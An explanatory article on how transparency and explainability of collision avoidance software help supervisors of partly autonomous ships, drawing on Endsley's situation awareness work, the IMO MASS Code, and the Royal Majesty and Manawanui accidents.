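# How transparency and explainability help supervisors of partly autonomous ships understand the automation

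## What does the supervisor of a partly autonomous ship do?

On a partly autonomous ship, software does some of the navigator's work, such as following a planned route or avoiding other vessels, while a human supervisor watches and can take over. The supervisor may be on the ship's bridge or ashore in a remote operation centre, a control room from which people monitor or steer one or more ships. Regulators call these vessels maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS, a term that covers vessels ranging from a container ship with officers aboard to a survey craft with nobody aboard.

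Human checks matter most in collision avoidance. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) expect trained people to keep supervising this task for the foreseeable future, because what happens at sea is hard to sense and predict, and because any manoeuvre has to satisfy the traffic rules.

### One encounter, with and without the software

A cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another vessel, three nautical miles ahead and three to starboard (the right-hand side), is heading west at 10 knots. On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch spots this vessel by eye or on radar and tracks its compass bearing. If the bearing barely changes while the distance between the ships falls, there is a risk of collision. Here it changes by only about five degrees in the first eight minutes. The officer decides which ship has to give way, chooses a manoeuvre, orders the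 turn and keeps watching until the other vessel is past and clear.

The COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, govern that decision. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one ahead. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way and should avoid passing ahead of it. The other, called the stand-on vessel, holds its course and speed, but must also act if the give-way vessel waits too long. In this encounter, the cargo ship gives way. The COLREGs call for action in ample time and for passing at a safe distance, but they don't give numbers for either, and much of a navigator's skill is judging what those terms mean in a given stretch of water.

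A collision avoidance system covers the same ground in software. It detects the vessel with radar, cameras or the radio signals that ships broadcast to identify themselves, and classifies the encounter as a crossing in which its own ship gives way. It also predicts the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two will reach if their tracks hold. The calculation is short. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the other vessel's position relative to the ship and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity. The gap is smallest after a time

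$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}$$

and the CPA is $|\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{v}t|$. For these two vessels it comes to 0.38 nautical miles, roughly 700 metres, in 16 minutes' time, with the cargo ship cutting across ahead of the other. That is close, and on the wrong side.

The system then looks for a better track. In the type of system that Jose and colleagues describe, the software simulates candidate tracks, gives each one penalties for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs, deviation from the planned route and similar factors, and picks the track with the lowest total penalty. In this case it might propose a 40-degree turn to starboard. If the ship turned at once, it would pass behind the other vessel and the CPA would increase to about 1.3 nautical miles.

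In the arrangement that Jose and colleagues assume, the system alerts the supervisor when the encounter begins and proposes a track. It can draw the track on the electronic chart, the screen that ships use instead of a paper chart to plot their position. The supervisor either approves the track or takes control of the ship. On some ships, the software carries out the manoeuvre without waiting for approval, and the supervisor decides whether to interrupt it.

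Approving a turn takes fewer keystrokes than planning one, but the supervisor still has to know whether the system has found every vessel that matters and whether a closest point of approach (CPA) of 1.3 miles is enough here. The CPA figure also depends on the other vessel holding its course, which it may not do. An officer who had planned the turn would have settled these points along the way, but the supervisor has to work them out from a screen in the time left before the turn.

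### On the bridge and ashore

Ships now in service divide this work between sea and shore in different ways, and publicity tends to overstate how autonomous they are. Norway's best-known example is the Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from Porsgrunn to Brevik. It made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. About a year later, according to its owner, Yara, three people still had to be on board to supervise it because of regulatory issues.

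Since then one job, the chief engineer's, has moved ashore. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a shore operator was approved to look after one vessel in July 2025 and two in October, and that a trial with three began in February 2026. The three are the Yara Birkeland and the grocery company ASKO's Marit and Therese. Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the technology, chose the engineer's role because it already consists largely of monitoring automated systems. Navigation remains on board. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* reports that by mid-2026 three ships were running without a chief engineer aboard, and that the partners' next goal was approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. The Marit's builders designed it to cross the Oslofjord with no crew, but it still sails with two people,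 who can take control if they need to.

Japan has gone further in automating navigation itself. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) lists four ships that have passed government inspection as autonomous vessels: the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and the Hokuren Maru No. 2, which carries farm produce on a route known for fog and fishing boats. The inspection covers the sensors and the software that plans routes to avoid collisions. By August 2026, all four were in commercial service, supported by two shore centres, one at an electronics company's headquarters and one in a trailer (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that staff at these centres can send a ship a new route, which it follows while under way.

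The Foundation rates these ships at "Level 4", meaning they can navigate without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. The grade is borrowed from self-driving cars because there is no agreed maritime scale. It describes what the equipment can do, not how a company runs the ship day to day. When the Olympia Dream Seto demonstrated that it could detect a ship ahead and reroute, its operator told JST, Japan's science and technology agency, that it would make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew knew the system better.

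A supervisor ashore cannot look out of the bridge window or feel the ship move, and may have several ships to look after. Kongsberg Maritime and the research institute SINTEF have been developing screens to help. According to SINTEF, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship meets a difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens change to give a full picture of that ship. If several ships are in difficulty at once, another shore crew takes over responsibility. This arrangement saves attention, but a supervisor may have only a few minutes to understand an encounter that an officer on the bridge would have watched develop. For now, the supervisor can usually ask someone on board, but that help will be lost when ships no longer carry a crew. Kenneth Vestly, who sat in the operations chair for the first three-ship shift, told Workboat365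 that dialogue with the crew made the work possible.

### Situation awareness and mental models

The supervisor is trying to gain what researchers call situation awareness. The American engineer Mica Endsley defined it as having three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what matters in a situation, level 2 is understanding what it means, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next.

In the crossing encounter, a supervisor reaches level 1 by noticing the vessel to starboard, its westerly heading and its speed. Level 2 is understanding that this is a crossing, that the cargo ship has to give way, and that 0.38 miles is too close. Level 3 is foreseeing that the other vessel will pass ahead if the cargo ship turns 40 degrees, and perhaps also that the new heading will bring the cargo ship near a group of fishing boats. The levels build on one another, and people can fail at any of them. A supervisor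 may read every figure on the display correctly and still mistake a vessel crossing from starboard for one overtaking the ship, which reverses who has to keep clear.

A supervisor's situation awareness has to include the software. Knowing whether the system has detected the fishing boats is level 1 awareness, and predicting what it will do about them is level 3.

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works in general, and it lasts longer than situation awareness. For example, knowing that the system assumes other vessels hold their course is useful on every voyage, at least until a software update, whereas knowing that the system has just begun a turn for the tanker is situation awareness and will be out of date in ten minutes. People build mental models through training and by watching the system at work. The Japanese ferry operator was presumably giving its crew time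 to do this.

A supervisor can know how the automation generally behaves without knowing what is happening around the ship, or the reverse. An experienced supervisor just back from a break may know exactly how the system treats crossing vessels but not know that one is approaching. A newcomer may have followed the approaching vessel for half an hour and still be unable to guess whether the software will turn the ship or slow it down. The two kinds of knowledge are connected, though, because predicting what an automated ship will do next depends heavily on knowing how it generally behaves.

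### What the international code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote its older rules on the assumption that every ship carries a minimum crew. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for ships that depart from this assumption, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships, so it does not cover a passenger ferry like the Olympia Dream Seto. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), a period of gathering experience with the voluntary code will come first, then IMO is to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, which will enter into force on 1 January 2032.

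The IMO puts a human master in charge of every partly autonomous ship, in every mode of operation. Masters may relieve one another during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. The master may work from a remote operation centre if nobody is on board, but should be on the ship if it carries crew or other people.

The code's provisions on supervision apply to the master and to all crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operation. They should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. They should also "always be able and prepared" to take over from an autonomous function without risk to the task, which is a lot to ask of someone watching several ships. To make this possible, the code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness before anyone assumes control. IMO's definition of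 situational awareness closely follows Endsley's three levels, and it includes perceiving the condition of the ship's systems as well as the surroundings.

A remote operation centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and its operators need qualifications at least equal to those the international training convention sets for seafarers. Operators should know the state of the data link, which systems they can control, and when the ship is outside its approved operating conditions. Only one place may control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly which one has control.

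Under the code, the interface should provide accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, with indicators that let an operator check the system's behaviour at any time. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. An alert should tell the operator enough to understand the consequences and choose a response, and where practicable one situation should produce one alert. A warning about a dangerous vessel should appear at the station where the operator handles collision avoidance. IMO also wants the software to be transparent and explainable, and uses both words broadly to cover data sources, design documents and audits as well as on-screen information.

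The code sets out all of this as goals. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a working group on autonomous ships at a professional institute for marine engineers, thinks this is sensible while the technology is changing so fast. But he warns in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (2026) that considerable work remains before engineers can show that a given system meets a requirement in the code. He gives the example of the limits of safe operation. Under the code, a ship should fall back to a safe state when conditions exceed these limits, but somebody still has to decide which wind speeds and wave heights they are and how the ship will detect them.

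The supervisor's display has the same gap, and fewer people seem to be working on it. Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that one current shortcoming of the field is too little attention to how people will supervise autonomous systems and intervene in them. "Sufficient information" could mean just the proposed track and the predicted CPA, or it could also include the sensor readings behind them or the manoeuvres that the software considered and rejected. The code leaves that choice to the screen's designer and the government that approves the ship.

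## Why must the supervisor understand the automation as well as the traffic?

When a supervisor approves a proposed turn, or lets the ship begin one without stepping in, they are judging that the software will handle the encounter. The software's success depends not only on the traffic but also on what it has detected, which mode it is in, what it will do next, and whether the encounter is within its limits.

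In the earlier example, a northbound cargo ship has a vessel crossing from starboard and some fishing boats to the north-east. Suppose the supervisor has a perfect view of the sea and knows every boat's heading and speed when the ship begins a 40-degree turn to starboard. In one case, the software has detected the fishing boats and will return the ship to its old course before reaching them. In the other, it has missed them, because small wooden boats return a weak radar echo and many broadcast no position, and the ship will carry on towards them. The supervisor should allow the turn in the first case and stop it in the second, but the sea looks the same in both, as does the ship's behaviour for the first several minutes.

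The software's mode and limits can be just as hard to see from outside. If the software is waiting for approval while the supervisor thinks it is already acting, nobody turns the ship. If it is designed on the assumption that other vessels hold their course, it may work well around a tanker and badly around a trawler that keeps doubling back. The supervisor can't discover that assumption by watching the trawler.

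A supervisor who doesn't understand the automation, and takes over whenever the ship departs from the manoeuvre they would have chosen, may override a manoeuvre that isn't wrong. The difference may also only show once the ship is committed. Working out every manoeuvre themselves would mean doing the navigator's whole job again, which leaves little reason to have the software.

### Task, agent and team

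Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* divides what a person working with an AI system needs to be aware of into the taskwork, the agent and the teamwork. At sea, the task is the traffic, the water and the rules that apply, and the agent is the software. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written with military operations in mind, lists many things to know about an agent, including its status and goals, the validity of its data, its level of confidence, its ability to do the job and its next actions.

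Awareness of the teamwork means knowing who is currently doing what. The National Academies expect tasks to pass back and forth between people and software during an operation, so a crew can't learn the division of labour once and rely on it. A ship's supervisor has to keep track of whether the software is steering or only advising. They also need a fair idea of how tired or overloaded they are, since either makes them less able to take over.

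These categories overlap, since whether the autopilot is engaged is a fact about both the software and who is steering. They are still worth separating, because a person can know the traffic thoroughly and be wrong about the software. Van de Merwe (2023), of the classification society DNV, applies the same scheme to collision avoidance in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, and pairs it with the supervisor's mental model of the system's logic, reliability, capabilities and limitations.

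Supervisors also cannot assume that the software's picture matches their own. The National Academies point out that people and AI systems have very different sensors and will probably interpret what they detect differently. An officer may see a kayak that the radar misses, and the radar may track a ship that the officer can't see in fog.

### How people fall out of the loop

People who monitor automation tend to lose track of what it is doing and struggle when they have to take over. Researchers call this being out of the loop.

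Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes this to a combination of causes. Displays may leave out what the supervisor needs or make it hard to find. Supervisors become less vigilant, especially when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. And a person who only watches is less mentally engaged than one who is doing the work, so they absorb less of what they see. Because of this last cause, telling supervisors to pay attention may not solve the problem. An officer who takes a series of bearings on an approaching ship and decides when to turn is likely to remember where it is, while a supervisor can glance at the same ship on a screen every minute and retain much less.

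Endsley bases what she calls the automation conundrum on some 30 years of research. The more automation people add to a system, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what matters and be able to take over when they need to. Adding automation can mean having the software do more jobs, run for longer, or handle longer sequences of steps by itself. Reliability could have this effect because, after two hundred uneventful crossings, checking the next one feels like wasted effort, and the supervisor has had two hundred fewer chances to practise. The psychologist Chris Wickens describes a related "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves performance in routine situations but can make the outcome worse in unusual ones.

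Most of the evidence comes from outside shipping. Endsley cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had great difficulty understanding what the automation was doing. In another review she cites, two of the biggest factors behind accidents and incidents were poor understanding of the automation and difficulty seeing how it was behaving.

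People are also bad at noticing that they have lost track of what is happening. An analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their situation awareness matched objective measures very poorly. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Endsley thinks both answers may be partly right, because a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more but at other times stops looking. People who don't know their attention has slipped have no reason to make up for it.

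### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near the island of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt. The officers had thought the ship was about 17 nautical miles further east. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces their error to a cable on the roof of the bridge.

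About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable came loose from the GPS aerial. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as though they were satellite positions, so it no longer corrected for wind and current. An east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship sideways throughout the voyage north, and nobody noticed for about 34 hours.

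The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on its screen showed the letters SOL and DR, meaning it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. But the letters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console. The officers knew what the letters meant and read positions off that same screen every hour to plot on the paper chart, but all of them testified that they hadn't seen the letters. Nothing changed at the console, where the map on the radar display continued to show the ship on its planned track.

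The officers therefore believed that they were on track, and their hourly plots seemed to confirm it. The plots agreed with the map, but only because both came from the same receiver. The officers' mental model of a GPS failure came from earlier voyages, when an unreliable signal made the map jump about and usually set off an alarm. That model was wrong for this failure, because the map was steady and the alarm was silent. The alarm was designed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. The GPS receiver was now dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed sensor, so the two positions were almost identical. The NTSB thinks it likely that the officers didn't know about this limitation.

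On the last evening, visibility from the bridge was at least ten miles. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then some high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer did not act on any of these reports. The ship grounded at 22:25.

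The NTSB blamed the officers' watchkeeping as well as the equipment and the training, and concluded that good traditional practice could have prevented the grounding. The view outside could have exposed the GPS fault, but the officers trusted the display over what they and the lookouts could see. An officer who knew that the GPS had been without a satellite signal since Bermuda would have had good reason to treat every unexpected light as a warning.

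### HMNZS Manawanui, 2024

The New Zealand navy's survey ship Manawanui was mapping the seabed close to a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, the ship was heading towards the reef at about 6 knots when the officer in charge tried to make a planned turn to starboard, but it held its course.

Two azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to steer the ship, were driving it. The autopilot was controlling their direction, so the officer couldn't turn them without switching to manual control. At 18:14:47 he called for the turn and the thrusters didn't follow. At 18:15:57 he told the officer supervising him that there was "no steering to starboard". About 45 seconds later he ordered the thrusters astern to stop the ship. Their power rose to 100%, but they were still driving the ship ahead, so it sped up. It struck the reef at about 18:17:59,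 doing 10.7 knots. Nobody disengaged the autopilot until almost ten minutes later, when the voyage recorder picked up someone saying "it was in auto and I didn't realise". The crew abandoned the ship, which sank the next day.

The crew believed that the thruster controls had failed. There was no evidence of a failure, but the mistake is understandable, because a broken thruster control and an engaged autopilot can look the same to the person steering. In either case, the thruster doesn't respond to the steering order. Nobody followed the bridge's instruction card for a thruster failure, which called for switching from autopilot to manual control. That would have given the officer his steering back even though the diagnosis was wrong.

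The mode was probably easy to check. International Business Times' *High-Tech Navy Ship Crashed And Sank* includes a comment that suggests this, saying the person in control should have leaned over to a panel and checked. Remembering the mode may have been harder. According to the Court's reconstruction, the ship went from autopilot to manual steering and back twice in nine minutes, and the last change came less than two minutes before the failed turn. Even the investigators had to infer several of these changes from how the thrusters moved.

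This is a clearer example than the Royal Majesty of people who understood the danger outside the ship but not the automation. In the last minutes the officers knew they were heading for the reef, and one said he was trying to save the ship. The New Zealand Defence Force lists poor survey planning, haste and inadequate training among the earlier failures that helped put them in that position. It also found that the supervising officer did not know enough about how the ship operated to supervise, and had not completed all the thruster courses.

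### What carries over to newer ships

Neither ship had a collision avoidance system that steered it around traffic. Their autopilots held a heading or followed a track, and their crews were navigating rather than approving proposals from software. Some of the equipment faults were also specific to that period. After 1995 the NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare several independent position receivers, and under the new international code for autonomous ships there should be a clear indication of who has control.

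Such failures could easily recur, however. On the Royal Majesty, the equipment lost an input and switched to a substitute that looked the same on the main display. In a collision avoidance system, the lost input might be a camera blinded by low sun, and the display could still look normal with only the remaining vessels on it. On the Manawanui, the crew were wrong about what was steering the ship. Passing control between software, a bridge and a shore centre creates more opportunities for that mistake than switching between autopilot and manual.

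A supervisor can also misunderstand more about a collision avoidance system than about an autopilot. An autopilot's plan can be a single heading or a line on a chart. The newer software also classifies encounters, predicts what other vessels will do and chooses among manoeuvres, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. The supervisor also has less time to find the error. The Royal Majesty's officers had more than a day, whereas the cargo ship in the crossing example has 16 minutes before the vessels are closest. *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of automated ships which found that people often need longer than expected to take over.

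Two accidents can't show how common such failures are, and investigators rarely hear about crews that misunderstood their autopilot without running aground. But in both cases the visibility was good, and the officers could have found out what was wrong by looking at equipment on or just behind the bridge.

### Would a better system or an alarm remove the need?

Another possible lesson from these accidents is to fix the equipment, and the NTSB's findings give this view some support. The Royal Majesty had a second position receiver, which used radio stations on land and was apparently working throughout. The NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two receivers' positions and sounded an alarm when they differed. The autopilot's manufacturer had gone further in its manual, warning that a navigator overseeing a faultless system could lose interest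 and proposing to automate the supervision as well.

Known failures should set off alarms, but the Royal Majesty already had four alarms that might have helped. The GPS receiver's alarm lasted one second and sounded in the chart room. The position-comparison alarm compared two estimates from the same sensors. The off-track alarm measured the distance between the planned track and the GPS position, so it stayed silent while the ship drifted off the track. The depth alarm could have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting for harbour. Each of these faults is easy to correct in hindsight, but an alarm is itself automation, with its own inputs and settings, and a supervisor who relies on its silence needs to know what it can't detect.

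Crews also come to depend on alarms. The Royal Majesty's officers were supposed to check the receiver's status on its screen, with the alarm as a backup, but they relied on the alarm alone. The researchers Wiener and Curry had warned of this habit in 1980, calling it primary/backup inversion. The NTSB had also seen it in a 1987 airline crash, in which the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the position of the wing flaps.

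Even when an alarm sounds, someone has to work out what is wrong. On the Manawanui, an alarm on the electronic chart began sounding at 18:15:20, and nobody on the recording remarked on it. The officers already knew that the ship wasn't responding, but they lacked the right explanation. A message that the autopilot was still steering might well have saved the ship, because it would have told them what the automation was doing.

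The other hope is for software that hardly ever fails. Despite the automation conundrum, better software can make a ship safer even as its supervisor gets worse at catching errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a system mishandles one encounter in 1,000, and that its supervisor misses one in five of those errors. That makes 20 accidents in 100,000 encounters. If an improved system mishandles only one encounter in 10,000, but its supervisor, who almost never sees an error, misses four out of five, the number of accidents falls to eight. It would have fallen to two if the supervisor had remained as good as before.

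Software that never made a mistake would need no supervisor. Until such software exists, Endsley argues, more capable AI will make the supervisor's job harder in some ways. Systems that learn from data don't follow written rules that a person can inspect, and if they keep learning, the supervisor's mental model of them can become outdated without anyone noticing.

Van de Merwe asks whether the supervisor should have to detect that a system is outside the conditions it was designed for, or whether the system should detect this and inform the supervisor. The second arrangement would save the supervisor a great deal of watching, but it depends on the designers anticipating what can go wrong. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark, because they did not expect a GPS receiver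 to send anything but positions calculated from satellite signals.

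## What is Endsley's distinction between transparency and explainability?

Endsley uses "transparency" to mean the quality of a display that lets a supervisor understand and predict a system in real time. Explainability is a system's ability to give the reasons, logic or objectives behind a decision or recommendation. On the cargo ship in the crossing encounter, a transparent display would show that the software has detected the vessel to starboard, is waiting for approval, and intends to turn 40 degrees. An explanation would give the reason for that turn, and it might come an hour later.

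Other researchers have adopted both terms but distinguish them differently. As a result, one experiment can use "transparency" and another "explainability" for much the same information given to navigators.

### Endsley's own version

In the conference slides *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) compares explainability with transparency. Explainability is often backward-looking, focuses on why the system did something, and is separate from the system's actions and outputs. Transparency works in real time and is part of the operator's interface. It is also broader, covering whatever the operator and the system both need to be aware of.

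To be part of the interface, information must appear on the display that operators use. The letters DR on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver were up to date and persistent throughout the drift, as Endsley wants in a transparent interface, but they were in the chart room, not on the map that the officers navigated by.

Endsley's example is the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner. Her slide has two labels, MCAS and AOA Disagree. MCAS is software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. AOA Disagree is a warning that two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the airflow don't match. If the aircraft began to dive, a pilot who saw both could tell what was pushing the nose down and that the software might be acting on a false reading. A full account of the software's logic given after the event would not help that pilot.

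The slides also list what a person needs to understand about an automated system: what information it has and lacks, what it is doing and why, what it will or could do next, and its limits. Under "why", Endsley includes the system's current goal and tasks and the logic that led to its behaviour. This is surprising because two slides earlier she described explainability as the part concerned with why.

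She partly resolves this in her contribution to *The National Academies Board on Human System Integration (BOHSI) Panel*, a paper by Warden, Carayon and colleagues from the same conference. She writes that people need to understand in real time what the automation is doing and why, and her examples of "why" are its current goal, its state and how it interprets its sensor data. She counts all of this as transparency. On this reading, a reason can belong to transparency if it describes the system's current goal and the supervisor can see it while it still matters.

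Endsley also thinks transparency meets more of the operator's needs than explainability does. In the panel paper, she complains that explanations are generally incomplete and too late, and often both vague and overly complex. Early AI programs could explain a conclusion by listing the human-written rules they had applied. Systems that learn from data have no such list, although researchers have had some success in extracting rules from them.

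Part of this complaint applies less to these ships. In the type of system Jose and colleagues describe, each penalty stands for something a navigator can name, so the navigator can read the reasons for a choice. But the complaint about timing applies to any software.

A system can have either transparency or explainability without the other. Warden and colleagues mention successful programs whose methods are opaque but which show users enough context to judge a proposed solution. Similarly, a supervisor can check a proposed track against the chart and the traffic without knowing how the software ranked it. Conversely, software could explain its last turn very well while its display failed to show which vessels it is tracking now.

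### The National Academies' definitions

Endsley's slides contrast transparency with explainability, whereas the National Academies' 2022 review, from a committee she chaired, treats explainability as one of two parts of "system transparency". The other part, display transparency, gives a real-time understanding of the AI system's actions, as part of situation awareness. Explainability gives information "in a backward-looking manner" on the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind the system's actions or recommendations. The slides distinguish much the same two concepts, but call the first one transparency.

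The National Academies' description of display transparency includes showing how certain the system is. They cite a model by Endsley and Debra Jones in which uncertainty can arise at four points, all of which occur in the crossing encounter. The radar echo may be unreliable. The software may have misclassified a crossing as an overtaking. The other vessel may not hold its course. Even if the radar data, classification and predicted course are all correct, the turn may not produce the gap the software expects.

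According to the committee, a display feeds situation awareness directly, while an explanation mainly improves the supervisor's mental model, which then improves situation awareness on later occasions. Suppose a supervisor learns in a review on Tuesday that the software brought the ship close to a trawler because it assumes that other vessels hold their course. On Thursday another trawler appears, and the display shows its predicted track as a straight line. Because of Tuesday's explanation, the supervisor knows to distrust that line.

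This is the committee's opinion, and the committee had fast-moving military operations in mind. Where people have time to take in an explanation, the National Academies expect it to help with the decision itself, for example when it accompanies a recommended course of action that nobody has yet decided whether to follow. "Backward-looking" therefore means only that the explanation concerns a choice the software has already made; the ship need not have turned yet. In the crossing encounter, the software could propose a track 16 minutes before the vessels' closest approach, which leaves time to read a sentence or two but probably not to study the whole calculation.

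Endsley has kept to this position since. The summary of her 2023 paper, *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, describes display transparency as "current and prospective", and explainable AI as primarily retrospective and directed at building mental models. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, also from 2023, she adds that a live display can reflect changes in a learning system that its users don't yet know about. But she also wants AI to explain why it makes a particular recommendation "in each case", which sounds more like help with the current decision than preparation for later ones. The division by time is therefore one of emphasis, and her wording ("often", "primarily") allows for exceptions.

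### From one explanation to a mental model

Explanations lead to mental models less reliably than the committee's account might suggest. Robert Hoffman, another contributor to the 2019 panel, points out that most machine-generated explanations are local, meaning they answer "Why did it decide that?" A mental model answers a global question, "How does it work?" The supervisor has to generalise from local explanations to build a mental model, and can do so wrongly.

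Suppose the explanation for the cargo ship's 40-degree turn to starboard is that it increases the CPA from 0.38 to 1.3 nautical miles. An equal turn to port would have left about 2.2 miles, but it would have taken the ship across the other vessel's bow. A give-way vessel should avoid that under the COLREGs, and the software gave this more weight than the extra distance. The explanation is true but leaves out this reason, so a supervisor could easily conclude that the software chooses whichever track leaves the most room, and then expect the wrong turn in the next crossing.

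Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a 2021 finding by Druce and colleagues that people readily adopt very inaccurate mental models of AI systems and that these models are highly resistant to correction. They also found that explanations had to fit the circumstances in which the behaviour occurred. A one-sentence explanation after a single turn may not be enough for a supervisor to build a sound mental model, and the supervisor may need to see how the software's reasons change from one encounter to the next.

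### The version for ships

Jose and colleagues credit Endsley with the distinction when they apply it to collision avoidance, but they base it on what the information is about rather than on time. They define transparency as sharing information about what the system perceives and is currently doing, and explainability as clarifying the objectives and decision-making behind those actions.

Their software reflects this change. It shows explanations before the ship begins its manoeuvre, on the same screen as the proposed track, because a supervisor needs time to absorb an explanation before responding. They call their method "post-hoc" because the software generates the explanation after the planner has found a track. Of the three features that Endsley's slides give to explainability, these explanations clearly have only one, the focus on why. They concern an action still to come and are part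 of the interface.

There are good reasons for the change. A supervisor who has to approve or reject a turn may need the reason now, and would gain little from hearing it at the end of the watch. Dividing by content also gives interface designers a workable rule, since it is usually easier to tell whether a line of text states an objective than to guess whether it will improve someone's mental model. But evidence for one version of the distinction doesn't apply to the other. If officers find it helpful to read the software's objectives before a turn, that neither supports nor undermines Endsley's view that explanations mainly help later.

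Other authors also draw the distinction in different ways. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes explainability by its content, as information about a system's reasoning and decision-making logic, and cites Endsley's 2023 paper for the claim that it improves a team's situation awareness. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* keeps the division by time, in which explanations cover past events and transparency shows the current state of the process. Verhagen's *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) proposes a third division, in which a system is transparent when it discloses information and explainable when it clarifies what it has disclosed. By that definition, displaying "CPA 1.3 nautical miles" is transparency, and adding a note that the figure assumes the other vessel holds its course would be explainability.

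### Chen's three levels

A model from the US Army Research Laboratory includes an agent's reasoning in transparency rather than giving reasons a separate category. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. An agent here is any system that acts with some independence, and the paper's examples are military robots and planning software.

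They divide this information into three levels. Level 1 is basic information about the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed action. Level 2 is the agent's reasoning and the constraints and opportunities it considered when planning. Level 3 is its projection of what will happen, including the consequences, the chance of success and any uncertainty in these predictions.

Chen and colleagues deliberately based their numbering on Endsley's levels of situation awareness, but their levels describe what an interface shows about an agent rather than what a person knows. Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one below, while an interface can leave out one of Chen's. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. For the cargo ship, that would be "40 degrees to starboard, CPA 1.3 nautical miles", which covers levels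 1 and 3 but omits level 2. A supervisor who read only this would have some awareness at Endsley's level 3, since they could foresee how the vessels will pass, but would not know why the software chose the turn.

Researchers more often count a system's reasons as part of its transparency than leave them out. The National Academies compared seven lists of what a transparent system should convey, including Chen's and Endsley's, and most included the system's reasons or decision logic in some form. Endsley's entry was the "understandability of actions", with "drivers" in brackets.

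### One turn, sorted three ways

None of these authors has classified the information behind the cargo ship's turn, but by their definitions, all three of Chen's levels would probably count as transparency.

| Information about the turn | Endsley | Jose and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected vessel: to starboard, heading west at 10 knots | Transparency | Transparency | Level 1 |
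| Encounter type: crossing, cargo ship gives way | Transparency | Transparency | Level 2 |
| Planned turn: 40 degrees to starboard | Transparency | Transparency | Level 1 |
| Predicted CPA: 1.3 nautical miles | Transparency | Transparency, unless it serves to compare two tracks | Level 3 |
| Sensor limits: radar may miss small wooden boats | Transparency | Transparency | Level 2 as a constraint, level 3 as uncertainty |
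| Current goal: pass clear of this vessel, then rejoin the route | Transparency | Explainability | Level 1 |
| Objective that decided the turn: a safe passing distance outweighed staying on the route | Explainability, or transparency if the display shows it live | Explainability | Level 2 |
| Reason for rejecting a port turn: it would cross the other vessel's bow | Explainability, or transparency if the display shows it live | Explainability | Level 2 |

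The sources disagree most clearly about the automation's current goal. Endsley lists it among the things an operator must be able to see in real time, and Chen treats it as the most basic kind of information. Jose and colleagues assign "underlying objectives" to explainability, which would include the current goal. In practice they might not insist on this, because a chart of the ship's track around the other vessel and back to its route already shows most of the goal.

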